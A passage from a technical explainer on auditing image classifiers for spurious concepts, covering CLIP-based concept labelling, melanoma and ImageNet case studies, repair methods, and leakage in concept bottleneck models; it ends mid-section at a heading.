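They flagged features with z above 3 that were active on at least ten such images. Suppose a feature's relevance to "crane" has a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.005 on pictures from the class. If its relevance is 0.030 on a picture of something else, z is 4 and the auditor inspects the feature. This test can flag a feature even if its label is on the valid list.

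People then reviewed the flagged features and sorted the failures into four groups. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues also tested whether a template and a fuller class description helped CLIP separate real members of a class from the misleading images. The last column shows the average change in AUC.

| Kind of failure | Example or description | Cases | Change in AUC with better text |
|---|---|---|---|
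| Word with several meanings | "Crane", a bird or a machine | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | Visible text affects the match | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | Something that accompanies the class | 57 | −0.005 |

Of these 232 cases, 154 came from ambiguous words or compound nouns, so most of the surprises came from how CLIP connects language with images and did not require a harmful visual concept. For example, a sound feature for construction cranes is misleading when the user means the bird. Better text helped with these cases but made almost no difference to spurious correlations, which suggests that rewriting a prompt cannot correct an association between an object and its surroundings.

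The counts do not measure how often CLIP makes these errors, because the search examined only images with high matches and unusual features. The z-score is most informative when a feature's relevance roughly follows a bell curve. In skewed data, values above 3 can be fairly common without indicating a fault, so the method needs human review.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues applied the same approach to a melanoma classifier built on a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output on average. The classifier used redness as evidence against melanoma.

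### Errors in the judging model

Both audits used a small version of CLIP, Mobile-CLIP-S2, to judge which concepts the components represented. Errors in this judging model can affect every score. This is a particular problem when the audited model is also a version of CLIP, because the two may share a mistaken association. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations or ambiguous language may affect their judging model.

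Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP detects a concept or only recognises the kind of image in which it usually appears. For each pair of classes, they chose a concept strongly linked to one class but absent from the other. They then compared CLIP's scores for images of the first class that contain the concept, images of the first class that lack it and images of the second class.

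| Images | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the group without the concept scored higher than the group with it, so guessing would give 50%. On ImageNet, removing the concept while keeping the class lowered the average score by 0.17, but changing the class lowered it by a further 4.36. CLIP's scores therefore depended much more on the class than on whether the concept was visible.

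The same error could make a spurious component look valid. For example, a component might respond to the grass beneath oxen. If its example images also contain parts of oxen, CLIP might give those images high scores for "hooves" even where grass hides the feet. SemanticLens reduces this risk by cropping images to the relevant area, whereas Kazmierczak and colleagues scored whole images. The failure rates therefore can't be used directly as error rates for a SemanticLens audit.

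Averaging many crops reduces random errors, but it cannot remove an error that occurs in most of the crops. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found systematic errors in concept labels from CLIP and two other vision models, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO. Errors on different concepts were also correlated. A judge that wrongly detects "hooves" in an image may also be more likely to make a mistake about "curved horns", so matches to several valid phrases are not independent evidence.

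The choice of judge also affects the labels. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests with generated images, SemanticLens had an average labelling score of 0.542 with Mobile-CLIP-S2, 0.518 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.491 with a version trained on the public LAION dataset. CLIP-Dissect's scores varied less, from 0.576 to 0.586. A judge also has to suit the subject, so Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to audit a melanoma classifier.

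The contrasting examples of Bouanani and colleagues offer a partial remedy for components whose example images share a distracting object. The method pairs each activating image with a contrasting one and removes some of what the two have in common. If p and q are the CLIP points for the two images, each scaled to length 1, the corrected point is

v = p − γ (p · q) q

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the correction removes. Suppose one direction in CLIP's space represents cartons and a perpendicular one represents cats. An activating image of a cat in a carton lies at (0.6, 0.8), while a similar image of a cat without a carton lies at (0, 1). Before the correction, "cat" is the better label, by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the activating image moves to (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" becomes the better label.

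Real concepts often overlap in CLIP's space, so subtracting too much can remove part of the concept the auditor wants to identify. The method also uses CLIP to choose the similar images, so a serious blind spot in CLIP may survive the correction. An auditor can repeat the scoring with a different judge and inspect the components whose scores change. Highly relevant components are worth inspecting even when the judges agree, because both may have learned the same association.

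## Confirming a finding and repairing the model

Flagging a component gives the auditor only a hypothesis about how the model behaves. The auditor infers the component's name from a few dozen images, with the help of a judging model that can be wrong. The auditor also measures the component's relevance on real photographs of the class, where the suspicious concept and the right object usually appear together, so the measurement doesn't show what the model would do if the concept appeared alone.

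An auditor can first ablate the component and see whether the output changes as expected from the component's name. The test needs a comparison, because removing almost anything from a network changes its output a little. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoder features in a toy network, divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affected the intended output about as much as the others.

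An auditor also cannot assume that similar-looking components do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features from autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect on an image network's output in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting.

### Testing the ox classifier without oxen

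In the ImageNet audit, neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people counted as evidence for "ox". If the classifier uses these concepts, pictures that show them without an ox should raise its "ox" output. Dreyer and colleagues made such pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion and compared the outputs with those for real photographs of oxen.

They summarised the comparison as an AUC, which here is the chance that a photograph of an ox gets a higher "ox" output than a picture without one. Suppose three photographs of oxen have outputs of 9, 7 and 4, and two generated pictures without oxen have outputs of 5 and 2. The photograph has the higher output in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

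When the pictures showed only one of the three concepts, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning the classifier almost always gave them lower "ox" scores than it gave real oxen. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of them. A picture can score lower than nearly every real ox and still have "ox" in its top five, because the AUC compares these pictures with real oxen, while the ranking compares "ox" with the other 999 classes.

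No one could have predicted this result from the component scores, because each score measures a single neuron. The test shows that concepts with little effect on their own can cause classification errors when they occur together, as they do in the training photographs.

Dreyer and colleagues also ran the test on VGG-16, which had no relevant neuron for palm trees. Both networks had AUCs below 0.9 for an Indian person pulling a cart in a savanna. When palm trees replaced the savanna, ResNet50v2 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as the component scores would suggest. This comparison is the most convincing part of the test because both networks received the same generated images, including any oddities in them.

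A concept can affect a model's output even when the AUC is high. Suppose a model outputs between 8 and 12 for real oxen, −2 for empty fields, and 1 for fields with palm trees. The AUC is 1 with or without the palm trees, even though they raise the output by 3. An auditor should therefore also compare pictures that differ only in the concept, and remove the concept from real photographs of oxen to see how far the output falls.

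In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. They tested for this with 75 real photographs for each of 100 classes, including bird feeders that classifiers labelled "hummingbird" and graffiti that they labelled "freight car". An ImageNet classifier trained to resist small malicious changes to images had an average AUC of 0.630 on this dataset, while several of the strongest classifiers scored above 0.9. Real photographs avoid the flaws of generated images, but Neuhaus and colleagues kept only those that had fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores show how classifiers handle hard cases, not how often such mistakes occur.

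### Checking the test itself

Changing one concept in an image without changing anything else is difficult. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator with separate settings for seven features on a dermatologists' checklist. They raised one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed, and recorded the change in each classifier's melanoma score.

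The settings also affected features other than their own. According to a separate concept detector, the pigmentation setting raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations but raised another feature, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. Changing only an image's overall colour moved the melanoma score by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, depending on the classifier, while the full pigmentation change raised it by 2.77.

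Rahman and colleagues tested whether their method could still identify the right concept by training 16 classifiers to detect one known feature each. They used pairs of images that differed in that feature but were similar in the other six, and the method identified the right feature every time. An earlier control for the veil had failed because its two groups of training images differed more in blood vessels than in the veil.

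They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which should have taught them nothing about melanoma. Four of these would have passed as pigmentation detectors under the original rule. After the scores were adjusted for scale, the real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation setting about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones, so that finding held up. But a statistically significant response from a single classifier would have been weak evidence. A similar control for the ox test would be to replace the palm trees with pines.

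### Auditing a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG-16 network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as "melanoma" or "other". They based the specification on the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma:

| Letter | Sign | Examples from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | "asymmetric lesion", "irregular pigment network" |
| B | Border | "ragged border", "notched border" |
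| C | Colour | "blue-white veil", "shades of brown" |
| D | Diameter | "larger than 6mm" |
| E | Evolving | "crusty surface", "bleeding", "growing" |

The last row is the weakest because a single photograph cannot show a lesion growing, and a crusty surface is only an indirect sign of change. The specification also listed signs of other skin diseases and of harmless lesions, such as a regular border. The list of spurious features included rulers, band-aids, reddened skin, hairs and ink marks.

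The network had neurons for several valid concepts, including blue-white veil and irregular streaks, but it also had neurons for measurement scales, blue band-aids and red skin. Band-aids and red skin counted strongly towards "other", while scales were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". The test set contained no melanomas with band-aids or reddened skin, so ordinary test accuracy could not have shown whether either would make the classifier miss a melanoma.

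### Pruning and retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. First, they pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer under study because the neurons' labels matched spurious concepts. Second, they retrained the model after removing training photographs with artefacts, which they found using the images that most strongly activated the flagged neurons. During retraining, they also pasted handmade artefacts onto randomly chosen images, so that an artefact no longer indicated the answer.

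Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The whole test set has 2,533 images, so the gain amounts to fewer than 40 melanomas and is weak evidence that either repair worked.

The more informative test was to add artefacts to clean images. Dreyer and colleagues copied rulers and band-aids from other photographs, and imitated red skin by tinting the whole image pink. Pruning reduced the effect of the artefacts only slightly. The pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by over 20% when they added the tint. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to artefacts. However, the retraining had also used pasted artefacts, so part of the retrained network's advantage may not carry over to real ones.

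### Why the pruned network still failed

The pruned network would probably have passed a second component check, because the neurons with spurious labels were gone, yet it remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. If an auditor removes everything a method can detect and then applies the same method again, the second result mostly confirms the removal.

In a VGG network, every signal passes through each layer in turn, so the tint must have acted through the remaining 472 neurons. Many of them may respond slightly to redness. Suppose the tint shifts the output by 0.5 through the 40 pruned neurons together, and by 0.01 through each of the others. The others contribute 4.72 in total, so pruning removes less than a tenth of the effect, even though no remaining neuron looks important. Alternatively, pruning may have missed a few neurons that respond strongly to redness, because they were mislabeled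 or polysemantic.

The tint may also test something other than the flagged concept. The audit found that red skin counted towards "other", so more red should have pushed non-melanoma images towards the correct answer. Instead, the network called more of them melanoma. The tint replaces 30% of every pixel's colour with the same pink, so it changes the lesion as well as the skin and reduces the contrast between them. These changes may cause part of the loss of accuracy.

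To distinguish these explanations, an auditor can run each image with and without the tint and record how much every remaining neuron changes. If the layer feeds directly into the output with weights wₖ, the effect of the tint is

change in output = Σ wₖ (aₖ with tint − aₖ without tint)

where aₖ is the activation of neuron k. The auditor can then ablate the neurons with the largest terms first, and repeat the test with the tint applied only to the skin around the lesion.

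| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Many neurons each carry a little of the concept | The effect shrinks slowly as the auditor ablates more neurons |
| A few neurons escaped the labels | Ablating those few removes most of the effect |
| The tint disturbs the lesion itself | Tinting only the surrounding skin has much less effect |

More than one explanation may be true. If redness is spread over many neurons, removing its direction may work better than pruning single neurons.

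### How well other repairs work

Neuhaus and colleagues removed spurious directions without retraining the classifiers. They split each class's output into contributions from different directions and set the positive contributions of the spurious ones to 0. This raised one classifier's average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The best classifiers improved much less, for example from 0.919 to 0.925.

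In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared removing a direction with methods that change the training. In most of their datasets, they made an irrelevant feature strongly predictive of the answer, leaving as few as eight training images for a combination that broke the pattern. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of answer and irrelevant feature.

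| Irrelevant feature | Before repair | Remove its direction | Penalise sensitivity to it | Add corrected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, in photographs of smiling faces | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Hospital's colour cast, a clue to both answers | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Hospital's colour cast, a clue to one answer | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

The two colour-cast rows concern tissue slides that may show breast cancer. To get the results in the last column, the researchers altered images until the classifier changed its answer, then retrained it on the altered images where the answer should have stayed the same. They used a network trained on balanced data, instead of a human expert, to select those images.

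Both training methods beat removal on eight of the nine datasets, but neither helped in the last row. Delzer and Bender explain that removing a direction can also damage sound concepts whose directions are not nearly perpendicular to it. Removal also affects every class, even one for which the concept is valid evidence.

Retraining can also leave much of the problem in place. *S²COPE* (2026) studied skin images in which coloured patches were associated with benign lesions. When the experimenters pasted a patch onto malignant images that a probe had classified correctly, the probe misclassified 74.9% of them. After they filtered out training images with patches and retrained the probe, it still misclassified 59.9%. The filter missed about a sixth of the images with patches, and removing the rest left the probe few examples from which to learn that patches are irrelevant. Pasting artefacts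 onto images of both classes provides such examples, which may be why Dreyer and colleagues had more success.

A smaller accuracy gap between images with and without an artefact does not always mean a better model. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a skin-lesion classifier was 26 percentage points more accurate on images with patches than on clean ones. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images reduced the gap to 11.5 points, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 61.5% to 53.0%.

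Pruning before retraining does not reliably keep a concept out of a model either. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) found that language models can regain a concept when they are retrained after losing the neurons most associated with it. The retraining data must therefore include examples where relying on the concept makes the model's predictions worse.

### An order for the checks

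These results suggest the following order:

1. Inspect the flagged component's examples and write down a prediction, including which answer the concept should favour.
2. Ablate the component and compare the effect with that of ablating similar components.
3. Test the model on images with the concept but not the object, and with the object but not the concept. Try combinations of concepts, and include control images with an equally large but irrelevant change.
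4. If the model fails, retrain it on data in which the concept no longer predicts the answer. Pruning or removing a direction is a cheaper first attempt, but it needs the same tests afterwards.
5. Repeat the behavioural tests with artefacts from a source that played no part in the repair, and check accuracy on clean images of every class.
6. Take a new inventory, because retraining may have moved the concept to other components or led the model to rely on a different shortcut.

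## Models built from a fixed list of concepts

The methods described so far start with a finished network and work out which concepts it has formed. Designers can instead build their list into the network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the standard design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. It works in two steps:

1. An encoder g turns an image x into one score for each concept on the list, usually between 0 and 1.
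2. A label predictor f, often a single linear layer, computes the answer from these scores alone.

For the pneumonia classifier, the list might contain lung opacity, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Each training image needs a label for every concept, c, as well as the correct answer, y. In joint training, designers adjust both parts at once to minimise

loss = task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c)

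The first term of the loss penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets the balance between them. In independent training, the label predictor is instead trained separately on the true concept labels.

A linear label predictor lets a user see how much each concept contributed to an answer. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) trained several models with this kind of predictor on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts. One of them identified a rose-breasted grosbeak mainly by its multi-coloured breast and the lack of a solid pattern on its breast and belly.

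A user who notices a wrong score can also replace it with the true value, and the label predictor then recomputes the answer. When Park supplied the true values of the five most uncertain concepts in each photograph, a basic model's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.8%. Park's own model also updates related concepts after each correction, since a black crown usually comes with a black throat. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 96.9%.

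Such a model is meant to conform to the specification by design, because every wanted concept has its own place in the network and no unlisted concept should be able to affect the answer. The loss in accuracy can be small. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.8% accuracy on the bird photographs for a concept bottleneck model and 74.9% for an ordinary network.

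### A correct label with the wrong meaning

The concept loss only makes each score agree with the labels, and a score can do that for the wrong reason. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* gives the example of a "has stripes" score that depends on the background or another texture. The scores are in effect probes trained together with the network, so they can learn a correlate, just as the probes for "horse" may have learned to detect pastures. In the X-ray classifier, the lung opacity score might depend partly on the hospital's label. A doctor would then see "lung opacity: 0.9" as the reason for a diagnosis that really came from the hospital's label.

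Researchers recognised this problem early. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two findings from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues looked at which pixels affected the concept scores and found that a score can be accurate without relying only on features of its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that continuous scores can pass the label predictor information about other concepts or about the answer itself, which became known as leakage.

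In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective. Training pushes each score to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They point out that, in the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

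### How a score can carry the answer

Kalampalikis and colleagues used a set of clothing photographs in which the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Suppose a model has only this concept and must distinguish T-shirts from pullovers, which are equally common. The true value of "tops" is 1 for both, so a model using that value can be right at most 50% of the time.

Suppose the encoder gives T-shirts a score of 0.9 and pullovers a score of 0.7. Both scores are above 0.5, so both correctly indicate that the garment is a top. But the label predictor can answer "T-shirt" when the score is above 0.8 and "pullover" when it is lower, and be right every time. The model appears to use the concept "top", but its answer depends on the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. If a user then corrects a pullover's score from 0.7 to 1, the answer changes from "pullover" to "T-shirt", which is wrong.

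Joint training can favour this arrangement. With a common choice of concept loss, a score s for a concept that is present gives a loss of −ln s, which is 0.105 for 0.9 and 0.357 for 0.7. The average is 0.231, compared with almost 0 if both scores were close to 1. But leakage can reduce the task loss almost to 0, from a minimum of ln 2 = 0.693 when the label predictor can only guess, so when λ is 1, leakage reduces the total loss. Raising λ does not reliably prevent this, since scores of 0.99 and 0.98 could carry the same information with a much lower concept loss.

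The formal definition uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, Cⱼ the label of another concept and Y the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the clothing example, the true label for "tops" carries 0 bits of information about which garment it is, and the score carries 1 bit.

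Leakage matters for a concept check because an unwanted concept can affect the model's output through a wanted one. The X-ray classifier could score lung opacity at 0.9 when the hospital's label is present and at 0.7 when it is not. The label would then affect the diagnosis even though it is not on the list of concepts.

### Testing for leakage

One test compares the model with the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the excess:

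Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

On a version of the clothing data with ten classes and eight concepts, a classifier given the true concepts was right 60% of the time. A concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, so Λ was about 31 percentage points. As the researchers replaced more of the model's concept scores with true values, its accuracy fell to 60%. The test works only if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the bird data, the true concepts determine the species, so Λ would be 0 no matter how much information leaked.

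In another test, Park removed the concepts' meaning by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a dog might have the labels of a picture of a bus, and then retrained each model. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which was 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A model that passes only 0s and 1s to the label predictor scored 1%. But a "label-free" model, which learns continuous concept scores from CLIP instead of from human labels, reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% with the real concepts, so the names of its 892 concepts made essentially no difference to its accuracy.

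Park also gave the trained models the true concepts. After 50 randomly chosen corrections, the accuracy of the 0-or-1 model on CIFAR-100 rose from 62.0% to 64.0%, while that of the label-free model fell from 64.8% to 61.2%. The fall is weaker evidence of leakage than the shuffling result. The label-free model has no natural value for "true", so Park replaced each score with an average from training images with the same label. The label predictor may predict poorly from such averages even without leakage.

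Almudévar and colleagues measured the leaked information more directly. They took a property N that was not on the list, and trained one classifier to predict it from the true concepts C and another to predict it from the true concepts together with the model's internal scores Z. If H is the remaining uncertainty, the share of uncertainty about N that only the scores remove is

share = (H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)) / H(N)

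They also built a "minimal" model with an extra penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the clothing example, the penalty would pull the scores for T-shirts and pullovers towards 3, and the difference between them would disappear. The table shows the leaked share for properties that help with the task and each model's accuracy, in percent. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple objects whose shape the model must recognise, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

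| Images | Leaked: ordinary network | Leaked: bottleneck model | Leaked: minimal model, strongest penalty | Accuracy: bottleneck model | Accuracy: minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |

On the birds, the bottleneck model kept as much unlisted information as a network with no bottleneck. On MPI3D, removing the leak lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%, so nearly all of the model's success had depended on information outside the list. Some of the leaked information was useless for the task. In Shapes3D, where the task was to identify an object's shape, the scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing orientation.

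The minimal model hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely when images are varied. A simpler remedy is to pass only 0s and 1s to the label predictor. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can affect which labels, so that "T-shirt", for example, depends only on "tops". Their model scored about 57% on the clothing data, just below the 60% maximum possible with the true concepts.

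### Is leakage always a fault?

All of these remedies lower accuracy when the list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is the normal situation, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If a list of animal features leaves out "scales", no model that relies strictly on the list can recognise reptiles well. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to allow "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions:

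- Sufficiency: the model keeps the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack.
- Localisation: the information about each listed concept is in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. This term is the task loss computed with every concept score set to its true value, so it trains the model to answer well when a user corrects every score.

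The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 listed concepts. It compared a strict model, which had no deliberate leakage, with a hybrid model, whose label predictor received the 22 concept scores and 500 further numbers with no assigned meaning. The hybrid model classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, and the strict model 47.6%. Their concept scores were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

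Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. The strict model and the hybrid trained with the extra term shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starting values (4.5). Without the extra term, the hybrid shared 2.0 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the strict model does.

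One answer is that the five largest weights are only part of the computation. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the strict model was wrong, and most of that gain presumably came from the 500 unnamed numbers. Small weights on so many inputs can add up to a large effect. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its answers either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This reply is reasonable if users mainly want accurate answers and some ability to correct them. But if the list is meant to guarantee that a diagnosis does not depend on the hospital, the 500 unnamed numbers remove that guarantee. An auditor would need to inventory them, as with an ordinary network.

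Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks. To limit reliance on such a side channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the whole channel off at random during training, which pushes the model to use the concepts where it can. They also estimate how much of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts and how much from the channel. Users can switch the channel off after training to see which answers the concepts support alone.

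Later in 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, a team that includes Espinosa Zarlenga, challenged the claim that these two conditions make leakage benign. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes as close as one likes to holding exactly.

Correcting a concept score can make the result worse because the label predictor may have adapted to the model's errors. Suppose a concept is present but its score is 0.7, and one of the unnamed numbers is 0.3. If the label predictor adds the two, it gets the right total of 1. When a user corrects the score to 1, the unnamed number stays at 0.3, so the total becomes 1.3.

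The extra training term covers only the case where a user corrects every concept. With dozens of concepts, most users will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the extra term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average task loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting level at some point.

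They then added another term, which penalises any rise in loss when a user corrects one more concept. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and accuracy barely changed, from 78.2% to 78.1%. Corrections tended to do more harm in models with less complete concept lists.

The 91.2% figure counts every rise in loss, however small. The worst rise in each model averaged only 0.0054, compared with a rise of 0.0198 after full correction in models without either term. However, these losses are averages over many photographs, so a correction could still make individual answers much worse. A designer who wants users to correct a leaky model should therefore test partial corrections as well as complete ones.

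### Tying each concept to visible examples

Stopping leakage does not ensure that a score has the right meaning, because a strict 0-or-1 score for "has stripes" could still depend on the background. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models* tries to make the meaning visible. The model learns a set of prototypes, which are example image parts, and stores them in a table with the concepts that each one shows. One row for photographs of faces, for example, pairs a piece of an image with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". To classify a new image, the model proceeds as follows:

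1. A segmentation network cuts out parts of the image, such as the hair, and masks everything else.
2. An encoder compares each part with every prototype and gives the prototypes probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The model looks up the concepts of the likely prototypes in the table. If a part matches a blond prototype with probability 0.8 and a dark-haired one with probability 0.2, "blond hair" gets a probability of about 0.8.
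4. The model rounds each concept to 0 or 1 and computes the answer from these values.

The table therefore defines each concept. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", an image part counts as red only if it is similar enough to one of them. Halfway through training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest real image part, so that people see realistic pictures. They also recompute each prototype's internal code from its picture, so the code cannot contain anything the picture does not show.

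The table compares this model's accuracy, in percent, with that of a standard bottleneck model. The first column shows results for adding pairs of coloured digits.

| | Coloured digits | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, standard model | 99.2 | 81.3 | 89.9 |
| Concepts, prototype model | 99.2 | 78.5 | 90.0 |
| Answers, standard model | 99.6 | 84.0 | 63.6 |
| Answers, prototype model | 99.7 | 83.0 | 63.4 |

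A person who finds a wrong row can relabel or delete it, and this changes the model's behaviour on every later image. To test this, the developers trained the model on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, so that some prototypes learned the wrong digit. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

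Users can also correct a concept for a single image. The model then rules out every prototype that disagrees with the correction, which can change other concepts too. This helped most on the bird images, whose concepts are strongly correlated. On the face images, correcting each concept separately worked better.

The table does not show everything that determines a match. A person can see the two prototypes for "red", but the encoder that determines which image parts are similar to them is a neural network. It might match a new part to a red prototype because of shape or texture rather than color. The rows would still look correct, since the fault would appear only when the model applies them. Inspecting the parts that match each prototype, including wrong matches, would be a useful further check.

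Masking gives stronger assurance about the pixels it hides. If the segmentation network passes on only the lungs, a label in the corner of the X-ray cannot contribute to the match. But the bird model treated the whole photograph as one part, so its prototypes include the background. The table also gets harder to read as it grows, but the model needed enough prototypes to reach good accuracy on images of simple 3D objects. However accurate the table is, it covers only the concepts that the designers listed.

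### When the list itself is incomplete

A missing concept can lower accuracy and also distort the listed concepts. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call this effect *Concept frustration*, in a paper of that name. They imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean can bring the traveller closer to both poles at once. The two concepts then seem to contradict each other because the traveller has no concept of depth.

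The contradiction appears in the signs of three relationships. The two distances normally move in opposite directions, so their relationship is negative. Greater depth goes with a shorter distance to each pole, so its relationships with the two distances are also negative. If depth were consistent with the other two concepts, it would have to go with one distance and against the other. Parisini and colleagues call three concepts frustrated when

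sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁₃ × S₂₃)

Here Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two listed concepts, and S₁₃ and S₂₃ are their similarities to a third, unlisted one. If Z₁₂ is −0.6, S₁₃ is −0.7 and S₂₃ is −0.8, the product S₁₃ × S₂₃ is +0.56, which has the opposite sign to Z₁₂. The degree of frustration is the size of this product, 0.56.

Parisini and colleagues look for the third concept by training a sparse autoencoder on the same activations and trying each of its features. They keep the feature that contradicts the pair most strongly. When the list has more than two concepts, they average the result over all pairs.

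#### Similarity that depends on the task

Two directions can be similar in ways that have nothing to do with the answer. Parisini and colleagues therefore train an ordinary network on the task and use it to weight the comparison. Let p be its predicted probability of a "yes" answer for an image, and let g list how fast the output changes with each activation. They compute the matrix

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

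over examples near the boundary between "yes" and "no". The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so uncertain examples count most. The task-aligned similarity between a listed concept's direction q and a feature's direction d is

S = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd)

For example, in a layer of two neurons, the directions q = (1, 1) and d = (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary similarity is 0. If the answer depends only on the first neuron, however, both directions push the answer the same way, so their task-aligned similarity is 1.

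Parisini and colleagues tested this on a simulated treasure hunt, in which a model classified whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance. The model was given only the distances to the two poles. The researchers simulated one world with a round Earth and another with a flat one. In the flat world, depth did not affect either distance, so it should have caused no frustration. Over 50 simulations of each world, the task-aligned score was significantly higher in the round world (p = 0.0054), while ordinary similarity did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.118).

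A p-value of 0.118 does not rule out some signal in ordinary similarity, but a larger experiment with 600 artificial datasets gave the same pattern. The task-aligned score rose when the missing concepts contradicted the listed ones (p < 0.0001), and ordinary similarity did not reliably detect the difference.

#### Why contradiction lowers accuracy

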